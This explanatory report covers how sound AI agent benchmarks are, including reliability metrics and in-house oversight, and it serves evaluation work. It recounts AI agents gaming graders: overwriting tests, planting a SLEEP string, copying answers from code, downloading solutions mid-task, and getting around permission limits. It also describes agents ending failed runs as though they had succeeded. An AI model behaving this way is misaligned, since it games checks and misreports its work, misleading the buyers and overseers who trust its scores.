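Transcripts reveal a fault only if some agent has run into it. Evaluators can also inspect the tasks and graders directly, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for this purpose. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items. Thirteen concern how a benchmark's makers report its results and limitations, and the other 30 concern two conditions:

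- Task validity (10 items): an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the task should test. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this condition.
- Outcome validity (20 items): the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. Weak tests and unreliable judging models violate this one.

The best-known finding concerns tau-bench, a customer service test. Some of its airline customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. The grader checks the database, so it also passes an agent that gives an empty reply. Impossible requests like these make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

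An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its k-run consistency is also 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten missed at least one of the 13 reporting items. Eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design, according to the paper. Kang, a co-author, writes in a blog post that eight had "severe issues" and that eight failed to disclose known issues.

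The counts also combine faults of very different importance. MLE-bench is one of the seven benchmarks with task validity problems, but it fails only the task validity item on stating the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is in the same group because an agent could overwrite its tests and score 100%. The count of seven out of ten shows that imperfect benchmarks are common, but it doesn't measure how wrong their scores are.

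The errors measured in benchmarks include some that raise agents' scores and some that lower them. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors, tests those programs with random numbers but never varies the shape of the data. Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. WebArena's judging model accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes when the right answer was 63 minutes. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked because the live websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. A search for ways to cheat wouldn't find OSWorld's error, since it doesn't raise any agent's score.

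Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which some of them had built. One of its attacks extracts information from a database by making it pause and timing its replies. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. The command could appear there without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Agents passed every trial run of another attack, which led the team to find a server that agents could reach without attacking anything. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10 points.

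The checklist has also missed serious flaws. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, recorded no vulnerabilities and called its evaluation process secure. Ten months later, BenchJack passed all 500 tasks without solving any. This supports the Berkeley group's argument that someone has to attack a benchmark to find out whether it is secure.

Mohl and colleagues combined the two methods by turning parts of the checklist into instructions for the models doing the review. They found a new problem in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs in sequence and read two labels off the final graph. The labels were also in the code that draws the graph, so GPT-5.4 copied them from there without running the programs. The reviewing models missed some flaws and raised many false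 alarms, but this flaw was clear when a person checked it.

### When the scaffold supplies the answers

CAISI's examples all concern what agents did during a run. A score can also be false because the scaffold's developers made the answers accessible to the agent. DebugML's April 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, distinguishes scaffolds that leak answers from agents that cheat.

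The maintainers of Terminal-Bench draw a similar line in their rules. In Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, they reserve the word "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about specific tasks. When the model itself exploits a loophole, they call it reward hacking. Their examples come from three submitters:

- OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. The maintainers removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologized publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, and said it hadn't known that this was against the rules.
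- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests as part of its setup. The company called this an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

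ForgeCode's case is hard to classify because the scaffold's routine produces the file, but the agent fetched the solution while working. The maintainers list it under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking.

A reviewer can find the runs in which an agent looked up a solution, count them as failures and keep the rest. But if the scaffold had the tests for every task, all of its passes are doubtful, and removing a few won't correct the score. The leak is also weak evidence about the model, which may get a valid score in a different scaffold.

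Under the new rules, submitters must provide a transcript for every passing run. A judging agent checks all of these for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings.

### Why a rare error can change a ranking

Grader gaming added a full percentage point to o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified, although CAISI's average rate across five models was only 0.2%. All five cases came from o4-mini, which cheated successfully on 5 of 498 tasks, while the other four models gained nothing.

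A difference of one percentage point can change which agent ranks first. Suppose five agents each attempt 500 tasks. Agent A solves 400 and scores 80.0%. Agent B solves 397 and gets credit for five more by cheating, so it scores 80.4%. The other three score lower and don't cheat. Only five of the 2,500 transcripts (0.2%) contain cheating, but they put the wrong agent first. If each agent had cheated on one task instead, the average rate would be the same and the ranking would be correct.

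Repeating the evaluation would reduce the effect of luck on both scores, but it wouldn't correct B's advantage if B cheats on the same tasks each time.

Gaps this small are common at the top of leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two best entries in mid-2026 scored 83.4% and 83.1%. Each agent ran the 89 tasks five times, so the difference is one or two runs out of 445. Disqualifying two of the leader's passes would drop it to second place. But the leaderboard gives each score a margin of error of about two points, so a buyer had no good reason to prefer the first entry even if neither agent cheated.

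Weak tests can have the same effect without any cheating. One SWE-bench task involves a charting program that mishandles missing values when it fits a curve to pairs of numbers. The test covers only cases where both numbers in a pair are missing, so an agent's fix passed even though it fails when only one is missing. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents could pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes. When the researchers added better tests, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard changed.

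Wrong reference answers make rankings less certain too. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries, and a check found that 11.65% of its reference queries were incorrect. To estimate the effect, Zhu and colleagues assume that a wrong reference always reverses the verdict. If *e* is the share of wrong references and *p*₀ is an agent's published score, its true score is then about

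*p* = *p*₀(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*₀)*e*

The first term covers answers that match a correct reference, and the second covers answers that fail to match a wrong one. The formula lowers the top agent's published score from 74.9% to about 69%. It keeps the agents in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them by nearly a quarter, so the usual sampling error spans more ranks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the top agent's true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. Their assumption is crude, because an answer that differs from a wrong reference may also be wrong, but a buyer still should not read much into the order of BIRD's top ten.

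Larger errors can distort a ranking less if they affect all agents similarly. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. It notes that in agent benchmarks generally, instructions can prescribe too much, tests can check too little, and outside software can change after the release. After the 28 tasks were repaired, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). A buyer using the faulty version would probably have chosen correctly between a strong agent and a mediocre one, but could have underestimated the share of tasks the agent could do by as much as 12 percentage points.

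## The view that benchmarks measure the wrong things for a business

Repairing a benchmark makes its score more accurate, but the score is usually an average. A third group of researchers argues that even a perfectly accurate average would mislead a company, because it leaves out what each success costs, how long a customer waits for it, whether the agent followed company policy, and whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. The group includes computer scientists at Princeton University, the makers of tau-bench, and the developers of several business benchmarks released in 2026.

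### How cost and consistency entered the debate

The argument about cost goes back to July 2024, when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published *AI Agents That Matter*. They re-ran three elaborate coding agents with high reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. The agents debugged their own code, searched through alternative solutions or wrote reflections on their mistakes. One of the simpler methods called the model again, up to five times, until the code passed the example tests, and raised the model's randomness a little with each attempt. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. LATS, one of the elaborate agents, cost more than 50 times as much as this simpler method.

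Repeated attempts can keep raising accuracy, so a leaderboard that ignores cost favors whoever spends the most. Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that researchers and buyers need different evaluations. A researcher comparing models can reasonably leave prices out, because they change over time and large providers can offer lower ones. A buyer needs the actual price, and technical substitutes for it can mislead. For example, Mistral advertised a model with a chart that measured cost by active parameters, the part of a model that works on each piece of text. On that chart, an earlier Mistral model appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for the Mistral model.

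The pattern persisted on later benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports two agents that differed by two percentage points in accuracy and ninefold in cost, with the more expensive one at $1,577. On a typical benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were worth considering on cost and accuracy alone. For each of the others, a buyer could get at least the same accuracy for less money, either from another model or by dividing the work between two.

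*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made consistency a standard measure. The researchers worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, and wanted to know whether an agent would treat the same request the same way each time. The best agent tested, based on GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

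### Four measures and how to calculate them

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) collected formulas for several of these properties in CLEAR, a framework for business agents, and tried it on six agents.

**Cost per success** spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successful tasks

The GPT-4o agent in tau-bench cost $0.38 per retail task. At a success rate of 61.2%, that works out to about $0.62 per success (0.38 / 0.612). This figure covers the charges for using the model but not the time employees spend fixing failures. A total also doesn't show where the money went, so *Beyond Task Success* (2026) traces each tool call to the information that a task required, which reveals wasted calls.

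**The on-time share** compares an agent's speed with what the company has promised:

on-time share = tasks completed within the agreed time / all tasks

Mehta sets the limit at three seconds for customer support and 30 seconds for writing code. Some benchmarks, such as *BC-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark for business management software, report an average duration instead. An average can hide the distribution. If nine requests take ten seconds each and a tenth takes ten minutes, the average is 69 seconds, although nine of the ten customers waited only ten seconds. A company should also count only correct results as completed, or an agent could improve its on-time share with instant wrong answers.

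**Policy adherence** counts broken rules:

policy adherence = 1 − violations / actions to which a policy applies

An agent's policy adherence score can depend heavily on whether it is calculated per action or per request. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, takes five policy-related actions in each, and breaks one rule in each of ten requests. Its adherence per action is 1 − 10/500, or 98%, even though it mishandled one customer in ten. The share of requests without any violation is 90%, which is probably closer to what a compliance department wants to know.

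Adherence to policy is also harder to observe than cost or speed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tau-bench's check of the final database can pass an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. When they removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there needed little more than common sense. Its score on airline tasks, where the rules are more unusual, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at MontyCloud, which automates cloud management. The company's agents completed their tasks but departed from company policies and checking procedures, and the existing evaluation methods did not detect this.

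For **k-run consistency** (success in all of k runs), the estimate for a task with n recorded runs, of which c succeeded, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the record were all successes. An agent with eight successes in ten runs gets C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 47%, for three-run consistency. The benchmark then averages this figure over all its tasks.

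Yao and colleagues write this measure as pass^k. Mehta writes it as pass@k, which usually means at least one success in k runs. As k grows, pass@k in its usual sense rises while pass^k falls, so a buyer should check which one a developer is quoting. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that modify data in commercial products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 58.8% all three times. BC-Bench omits the at-least-once figure because its intended users wouldn't keep retrying a task until it worked.

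Benchmarks also differ on what counts as a failed run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and discards runs that failed because of the surrounding infrastructure, such as a crashed sandbox, which isolates the agent's own behavior. But an outage can still leave a customer without a refund, so a buyer might want results both with and without those runs.

### Three agents that all score 70%

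The following three imaginary agents have the same average score, but differ in how their successes are spread over the tasks.

| Agent | Chance of success | Single-run score | Succeeds in all of 8 runs | Succeeds in at least 1 of 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.7 on every task | 70% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| Mixed | 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.5 on the other half | 70% | 22% | 99.8% |
| Steady | 1 on 70% of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

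If runs are independent, the erratic agent's eight-run consistency is 0.7⁸ = 0.058. The mixed agent's consistency is the average of 0.9⁸ and 0.5⁸, which is (0.430 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.217. Almost all of that figure comes from the easier half of the tasks. The steady agent's consistency stays the same no matter how many times it runs.

Suppose a company uses each agent on its customer service desk. The erratic agent can fail on any request, so two customers who ask for the same refund may get different answers. The manager can't send the difficult cases to an employee, because no kind of case is more difficult for the agent than another. But retrying helps when a failure is obvious and harmless, such as when the agent can't find an order. A second attempt then raises the chance of success to 91%.

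The mixed agent lets the manager divide the work. If it succeeds 90% of the time on questions about deliveries and 50% of the time on exchanges, employees can take over the exchanges. The agent will still fail unpredictably on one delivery question in ten, so someone has to keep checking its work.

With the steady agent, the desk soon learns which requests to pass to an employee and can leave the rest to the agent. Retrying a failed request is pointless because it will fail again. This is the easiest agent to manage, even though it always fails the same 30% of the tasks and the erratic agent occasionally solves all of them.

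The 6% and 70% figures describe one request repeated eight times, not eight different customers. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random from the whole set, all three agents have the same 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of getting all eight right. Each agent also fails about 30 customers in 100. The steady agent has the advantage of failing predictably, but a company benefits only if it can recognize the failing requests in advance and send them elsewhere.

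Real customers also rarely repeat a request exactly, so *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measures consistency across different cases of the same type. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.3% of single cases, but its average chance of handling ten cases of one type without a failure was 9.1%. Command-line agents did best on well-specified entries such as catalog orders, but they never handled ten in a row on tasks where they had to read or calculate a displayed value.

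### Research on agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended this approach beyond repeated runs. They borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as several separate properties, and defined 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets similar results, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
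- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm the violations could do.

Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent above would score 0.16, the mixed agent 0.32 and the steady agent 1. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

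Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 public questions and at each of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could, but results still varied from run to run. In further tests, they reworded the requests, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the formats of dates and field names, and asked the agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

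Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The models' confidence became more realistic on average, but on GAIA they didn't get noticeably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A service desk would need this ability if it wanted the agent to choose which requests to hand over.

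The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full and corrected sets, and the agents' confidence ratings looked better on the corrected one. An agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident if the grader marks that answer wrong. Accurate grading is therefore as important for measuring reliability as it is for measuring success rates.

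The paper uses only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and acknowledges that this is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise combines repeated runs with changed inputs and tool faults.

### Benchmarks built around business work

Several benchmarks released in 2026 apply these measures to office tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026), a project of Microsoft and four universities, reports the largest set of repeated runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. The grader then checks the company's records for the required changes and for any that the agent shouldn't have made.

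Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. The table divides the tasks into those that a model solved always, sometimes or never. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same classification.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
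| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the steady agent. It solved 231 of the 507 tasks (46%) in all 20 runs, against 13% for Kimi-K3. (Li and colleagues report 46.9% and 17.6% because their formula gives partial credit for tasks solved in, for example, 19 of 20 runs.) A buyer who looked only at averages would prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, although the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs is 103 higher for GPT-6 Astra.

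These results suggest that consistency may now be improving faster than Rabanser and colleagues found. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which weren't in their study, each solved nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs as the older GPT-5.4. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally. In 67%, it had also changed the company's records, and its last tool call had returned no error. An employee who read only the agent's closing message would have thought most of these requests were complete.

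Work that passes between departments is harder still. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the systems its role requires. For example, an IT desk agent that needs a change to a personnel record has to ask the human resources agent and pass on the necessary details. In 100 of the 300 tasks, finance, legal and procurement agents must decide whether a request complies with written policy and cite the rule that applies.

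The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. On operational tasks with several stages, it passed 78% of the stages but completed only 50% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 42% of the stages and completed two of the 40 tasks. No model got more than eight of the 20 multi-stage approvals right. Some agents that couldn't find an existing record created a duplicate. A buyer who looked at how well each agent did its own part would badly overestimate how often the work got finished.

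EntCollabBench also shows a conflict between dependability and token use. According to Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs often involved repeated checks and long exchanges between agents, which made them more dependable but used far more tokens. The grading has a weakness because the three models that act as judges were also among the models tested. They vote on whether each agent did its part, using a reference solution and the recorded changes to the data. The top-ranked model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was not a judge.

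### Objections to measuring more

The objection that capable agents will be reliable anyway, making separate measures unnecessary, holds only for agents with very high average success rates. For an agent with an average success rate of p, k-run consistency lies between pᵏ (the erratic agent) and p (the steady agent). At an average of 99%, eight-run consistency is at least 92%, so measuring it adds little. At 70%, it can range from 6% to 70%. The averages on the business benchmarks above are mostly below 75%, where the separate measure is most informative.

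Combining the measures raises a different problem. CLEAR allows a company to add them into one score:

score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × speed + w₃ × success + w₄ × policy and security + w₅ × consistency

The weights add up to 1, and Mehta suggests either equal weights or a set that suits the industry. But the choice of weights can determine which model ranks higher. If a buyer combines only average success and 20-run consistency from Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-6 Astra when consistency's weight is below about 26%, and GPT-6 Astra ranks higher when it is above that. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell that the result depended on the weights.

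CLEAR also rescales cost and speed relative to the other agents in the comparison. Suppose the cheapest agent gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. If one agent costs $1 per task and another costs $2, the second gets 0. Adding a third agent at $11 raises the second agent's cost score to 0.9, even though that agent hasn't changed.

Keeping the measures separate avoids both problems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, and also recommends that evaluators set minimum results before running any tests. Rabanser and colleagues combine some measures but leave safety out of their overall score, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. Choosing a minimum is also a judgment, and a strict one may rule out every agent. Mehta proposes eight-run consistency of at least 80% for critical uses. All 18 models would fail that standard on Thinkingbox-Bench,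 since consistency can't exceed average success.

Critics can also object that every new measure can be gamed. An agent could reduce its costs by skipping checks, or achieve perfect policy adherence by passing every sensitive request to an employee. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Using separate measures gives some protection, because an agent that refuses difficult work will have a low success rate. But it gives almost none against an exploit of the grader. The nine-line file that defeats SWE-bench would score very well on cost, delay and consistency, so a company would still need a secure benchmark.

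Finally, a failure may not matter much if a person catches it cheaply. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point. They note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the suggestions before using them. If an employee checks every result and redoes the failures, the expected cost of a request is

agent's cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × cost of doing the request by hand

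Suppose these costs are $0.40, $1 and $5. At a 70% success rate, each request costs $0.40 + $1 + $1.50 = $2.90, compared with $5 without the agent. Consistency doesn't appear in the formula, so the three imaginary agents are equally good value. For a company that checks everything, the average success rate may be enough.

Consistency becomes valuable when the company wants to stop checking. Once the desk knows which requests the steady agent can handle, it can leave those to the agent at $0.40 each and give the other 30% to employees at $5, which lowers the average cost to $1.78. It can't safely do this with the erratic agent. The objection also depends on checking being cheap, and the failed runs in Thinkingbox-Bench suggest that it often isn't. If an employee has to compare the company's records with its policy to notice a mistake, checking might cost $4 instead of $1. Each request would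 then cost $5.90 on average, more than having an employee do the work from the start.

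## The view that a company must rely on its own tests and supervision

Even when a public benchmark measures cost, speed and consistency, it uses somebody else's tasks, not the company's. Many people who build agents for companies therefore put little weight on public scores. They test an agent on their own cases, restrict what it can do, and have employees check its work.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of this practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They describe what teams do, but they don't argue that companies should give up benchmarks. Some of the researchers also worked on the Berkeley audit or the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

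### What teams with deployed agents do

All 20 interviewed teams had agents that served real users, 14 in full production and six in late pilots. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results come from far fewer than 86 people.

| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team uses no benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
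| The agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 23 of 31 survey respondents |
| A judging model checks the output | 52% | 16 of 31 survey respondents |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 13 of 31 survey respondents |
| The agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 41 of 60 survey respondents |

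These percentages are rough. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, the true share behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and the researchers instead recruited largely through their own professional networks and at events about agents. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the 74% shows only that human checking is common, although Pan and colleagues write that these respondents depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The researchers advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

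The study also can't show that these habits made the agents succeed. Its main results leave out agents that companies had withdrawn, which may have had just as much supervision. The teams used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the ten-step limit may already be out of date.

### Why so few teams use a benchmark

Pan and colleagues count any curated set of tasks with expected results as a benchmark, including one a company makes for itself. The 15 teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live agent, and A/B tests, in which the team gives different users different versions and compares the results. The interviews suggest three reasons.

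Regulated fields have little public data. One team that automates insurance work needed months of collection and expert labeling to create its own test data. Clients also differ. A team that automates communication for other businesses has to fit its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so a test written for one client may not suit the next.

The third difficulty is that the correct result may not be known for some time, so no grader can mark the agent's work on the day. A coding agent's team can run the code and its tests within minutes, but when an agent helps with insurance decisions, a mistake may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

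Teams also had reason to distrust public scores because they had fitted their prompts and scaffolds to one model's behavior, and a newer model could break a working agent. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. A company that switches to the model with the higher benchmark score may therefore end up with a worse agent.

In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models. Several consulted leaderboards to shortlist models, but none ran a large public benchmark suite on the finished product. One called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

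### How a team builds its own test set

Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks. Suppose an online shop wants to test an agent that handles refunds. Combining the guide with the experience of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, gives roughly this procedure:

1. Collect real cases. The shop takes past refund requests from its support queue, beginning with those that went wrong, and adds the checks that employees already do by hand before each release.
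2. Write down the correct outcome. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an agent's attempt. A worked solution that passes the grader proves that the task is possible. If a strong agent fails in every run, the task is probably faulty.
3. Include cases where the agent should do nothing. If every customer in the test deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone will pass. Anthropic had to balance its own tests of web search in this way, because a test that only rewards searching can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.
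4. Copy the real working conditions. The agent should have the same scaffold and tools as in daily use, and each run should start from a clean environment.
5. Choose the graders. A script can check whether the refund is in the database. For the tone of the reply, the shop needs a judging model with a written rubric and permission to answer "Unknown". Anthropic advises grading the result and not the exact steps, since agents often find valid routes that nobody expected.
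6. Read transcripts and keep adding cases. Once the agent passes a task almost every time, the task moves to a regression set, which the team reruns after each change to make sure that nothing has broken.

The judging model needs a test of its own. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how the company did this for Sidekick, an assistant for shop owners. It sampled real conversations, had at least three product experts label them, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

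κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each pass 80% of conversations. They would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

Shopify's experts also reached a κ of 0.69 with one another. Its judging model began at 0.02, barely better than guessing, and the team raised this to 0.61 by repeatedly revising the model's instructions. In the example above, a judge with a κ of 0.02 would still agree with a person on almost 69% of conversations, so a team that looked only at the raw percentage might have kept it.

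### Limiting the harm from mistakes

No test set covers everything, so teams also try to limit the harm mistakes can do. The simplest way is to give the agent read-only access, as six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did. One agent investigates software outages, writes a report and proposes a plan, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. The refund agent could start the same way, by drafting refunds for an employee to issue.

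An agent that makes changes can work in a sandbox first. One team's agent updates old code in a copy of the real system, and software checks the changes before they go into the real one. Another team put its own layer of simplified commands between the agent and the company's tools, so the agent can't reach anything else. A third gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

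The insurance agent works in a fixed order. It looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. In systems that serve outside customers, teams often require a person's approval at critical points. To save time, some teams have a judging model rate its confidence in each answer, and experts then review all the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest.

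The last safeguard is staged release. Many teams let their own employees use the agent before any customer does, because employees can report errors and the errors have smaller consequences. A company can then give the agent a small share of customers' requests and compare the results with those of the existing system.

Shopify trained a smaller model to build automated workflows for shop owners. On an in-house test of 300 handmade examples, the new agent matched the existing one. Shopify then gave it 1% of real traffic, and the share of workflows that shop owners switched on was 35% lower than with the old agent. The test examples covered the requests the team had expected, but real users also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails, connect other companies' software, or just ask a question.

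The switch-on rate is a noisy measure, as Shopify acknowledges, because it partly reflects shop owners' habits. But the result still gives companies reason to be cautious about their own tests, because Shopify's own test missed the problem. The small release kept 99% of traffic away from the weaker agent, and Shopify closed the gap in two weeks with training examples of the missing kinds.

### How much a small test can show

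An agent that passes 40 of 50 tasks scores 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way, so the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be 69% or 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. To reach five points, the company would need about 246.

This formula can mislead when a test is small, especially when the score is near 100%. If the agent passes all 50 tasks, the margin is zero, as if the agent could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 tasks. The usual formula was often unreliable, while the Wilson interval, an alternative, contained the true pass rate close to the intended 95% of the time. The Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89% for 40 passes out of 50, and from 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

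Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks still makes sense for a team developing an agent, because early changes tend to have large effects. Fifty tasks are enough to notice a rise from 40% to 80%, but too few to choose between two finished agents that score 78% and 82%.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more runs, just as ruling out rare cheating takes thousands of transcripts. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that gets this result can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. At that confidence level, the highest plausible failure rate after a test with no failures is about three divided by the number of runs. Fifty runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 6%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

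A single failure raises the requirement from about 300 runs to 473. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the company allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. To pass such a test reliably, an agent has to be much better than the standard the company wants to enforce.

The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the agent's future work. Running 50 tasks six times each gives 300 runs, but they give little evidence of how the agent would handle a kind of request that isn't among the 50. Shopify's test had 300 examples, and thousands more of the same kinds wouldn't have shown that people wanted to edit their workflows.

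### Whether people catch the mistakes

Companies often rely on employees to catch what the tests miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

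Anthropic ran this study to support replacing such requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, an approval step that stops one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A company may therefore get more attention from its reviewers by asking them for a few substantial decisions than for dozens of small ones.

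The same decline may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on the code also fell, from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

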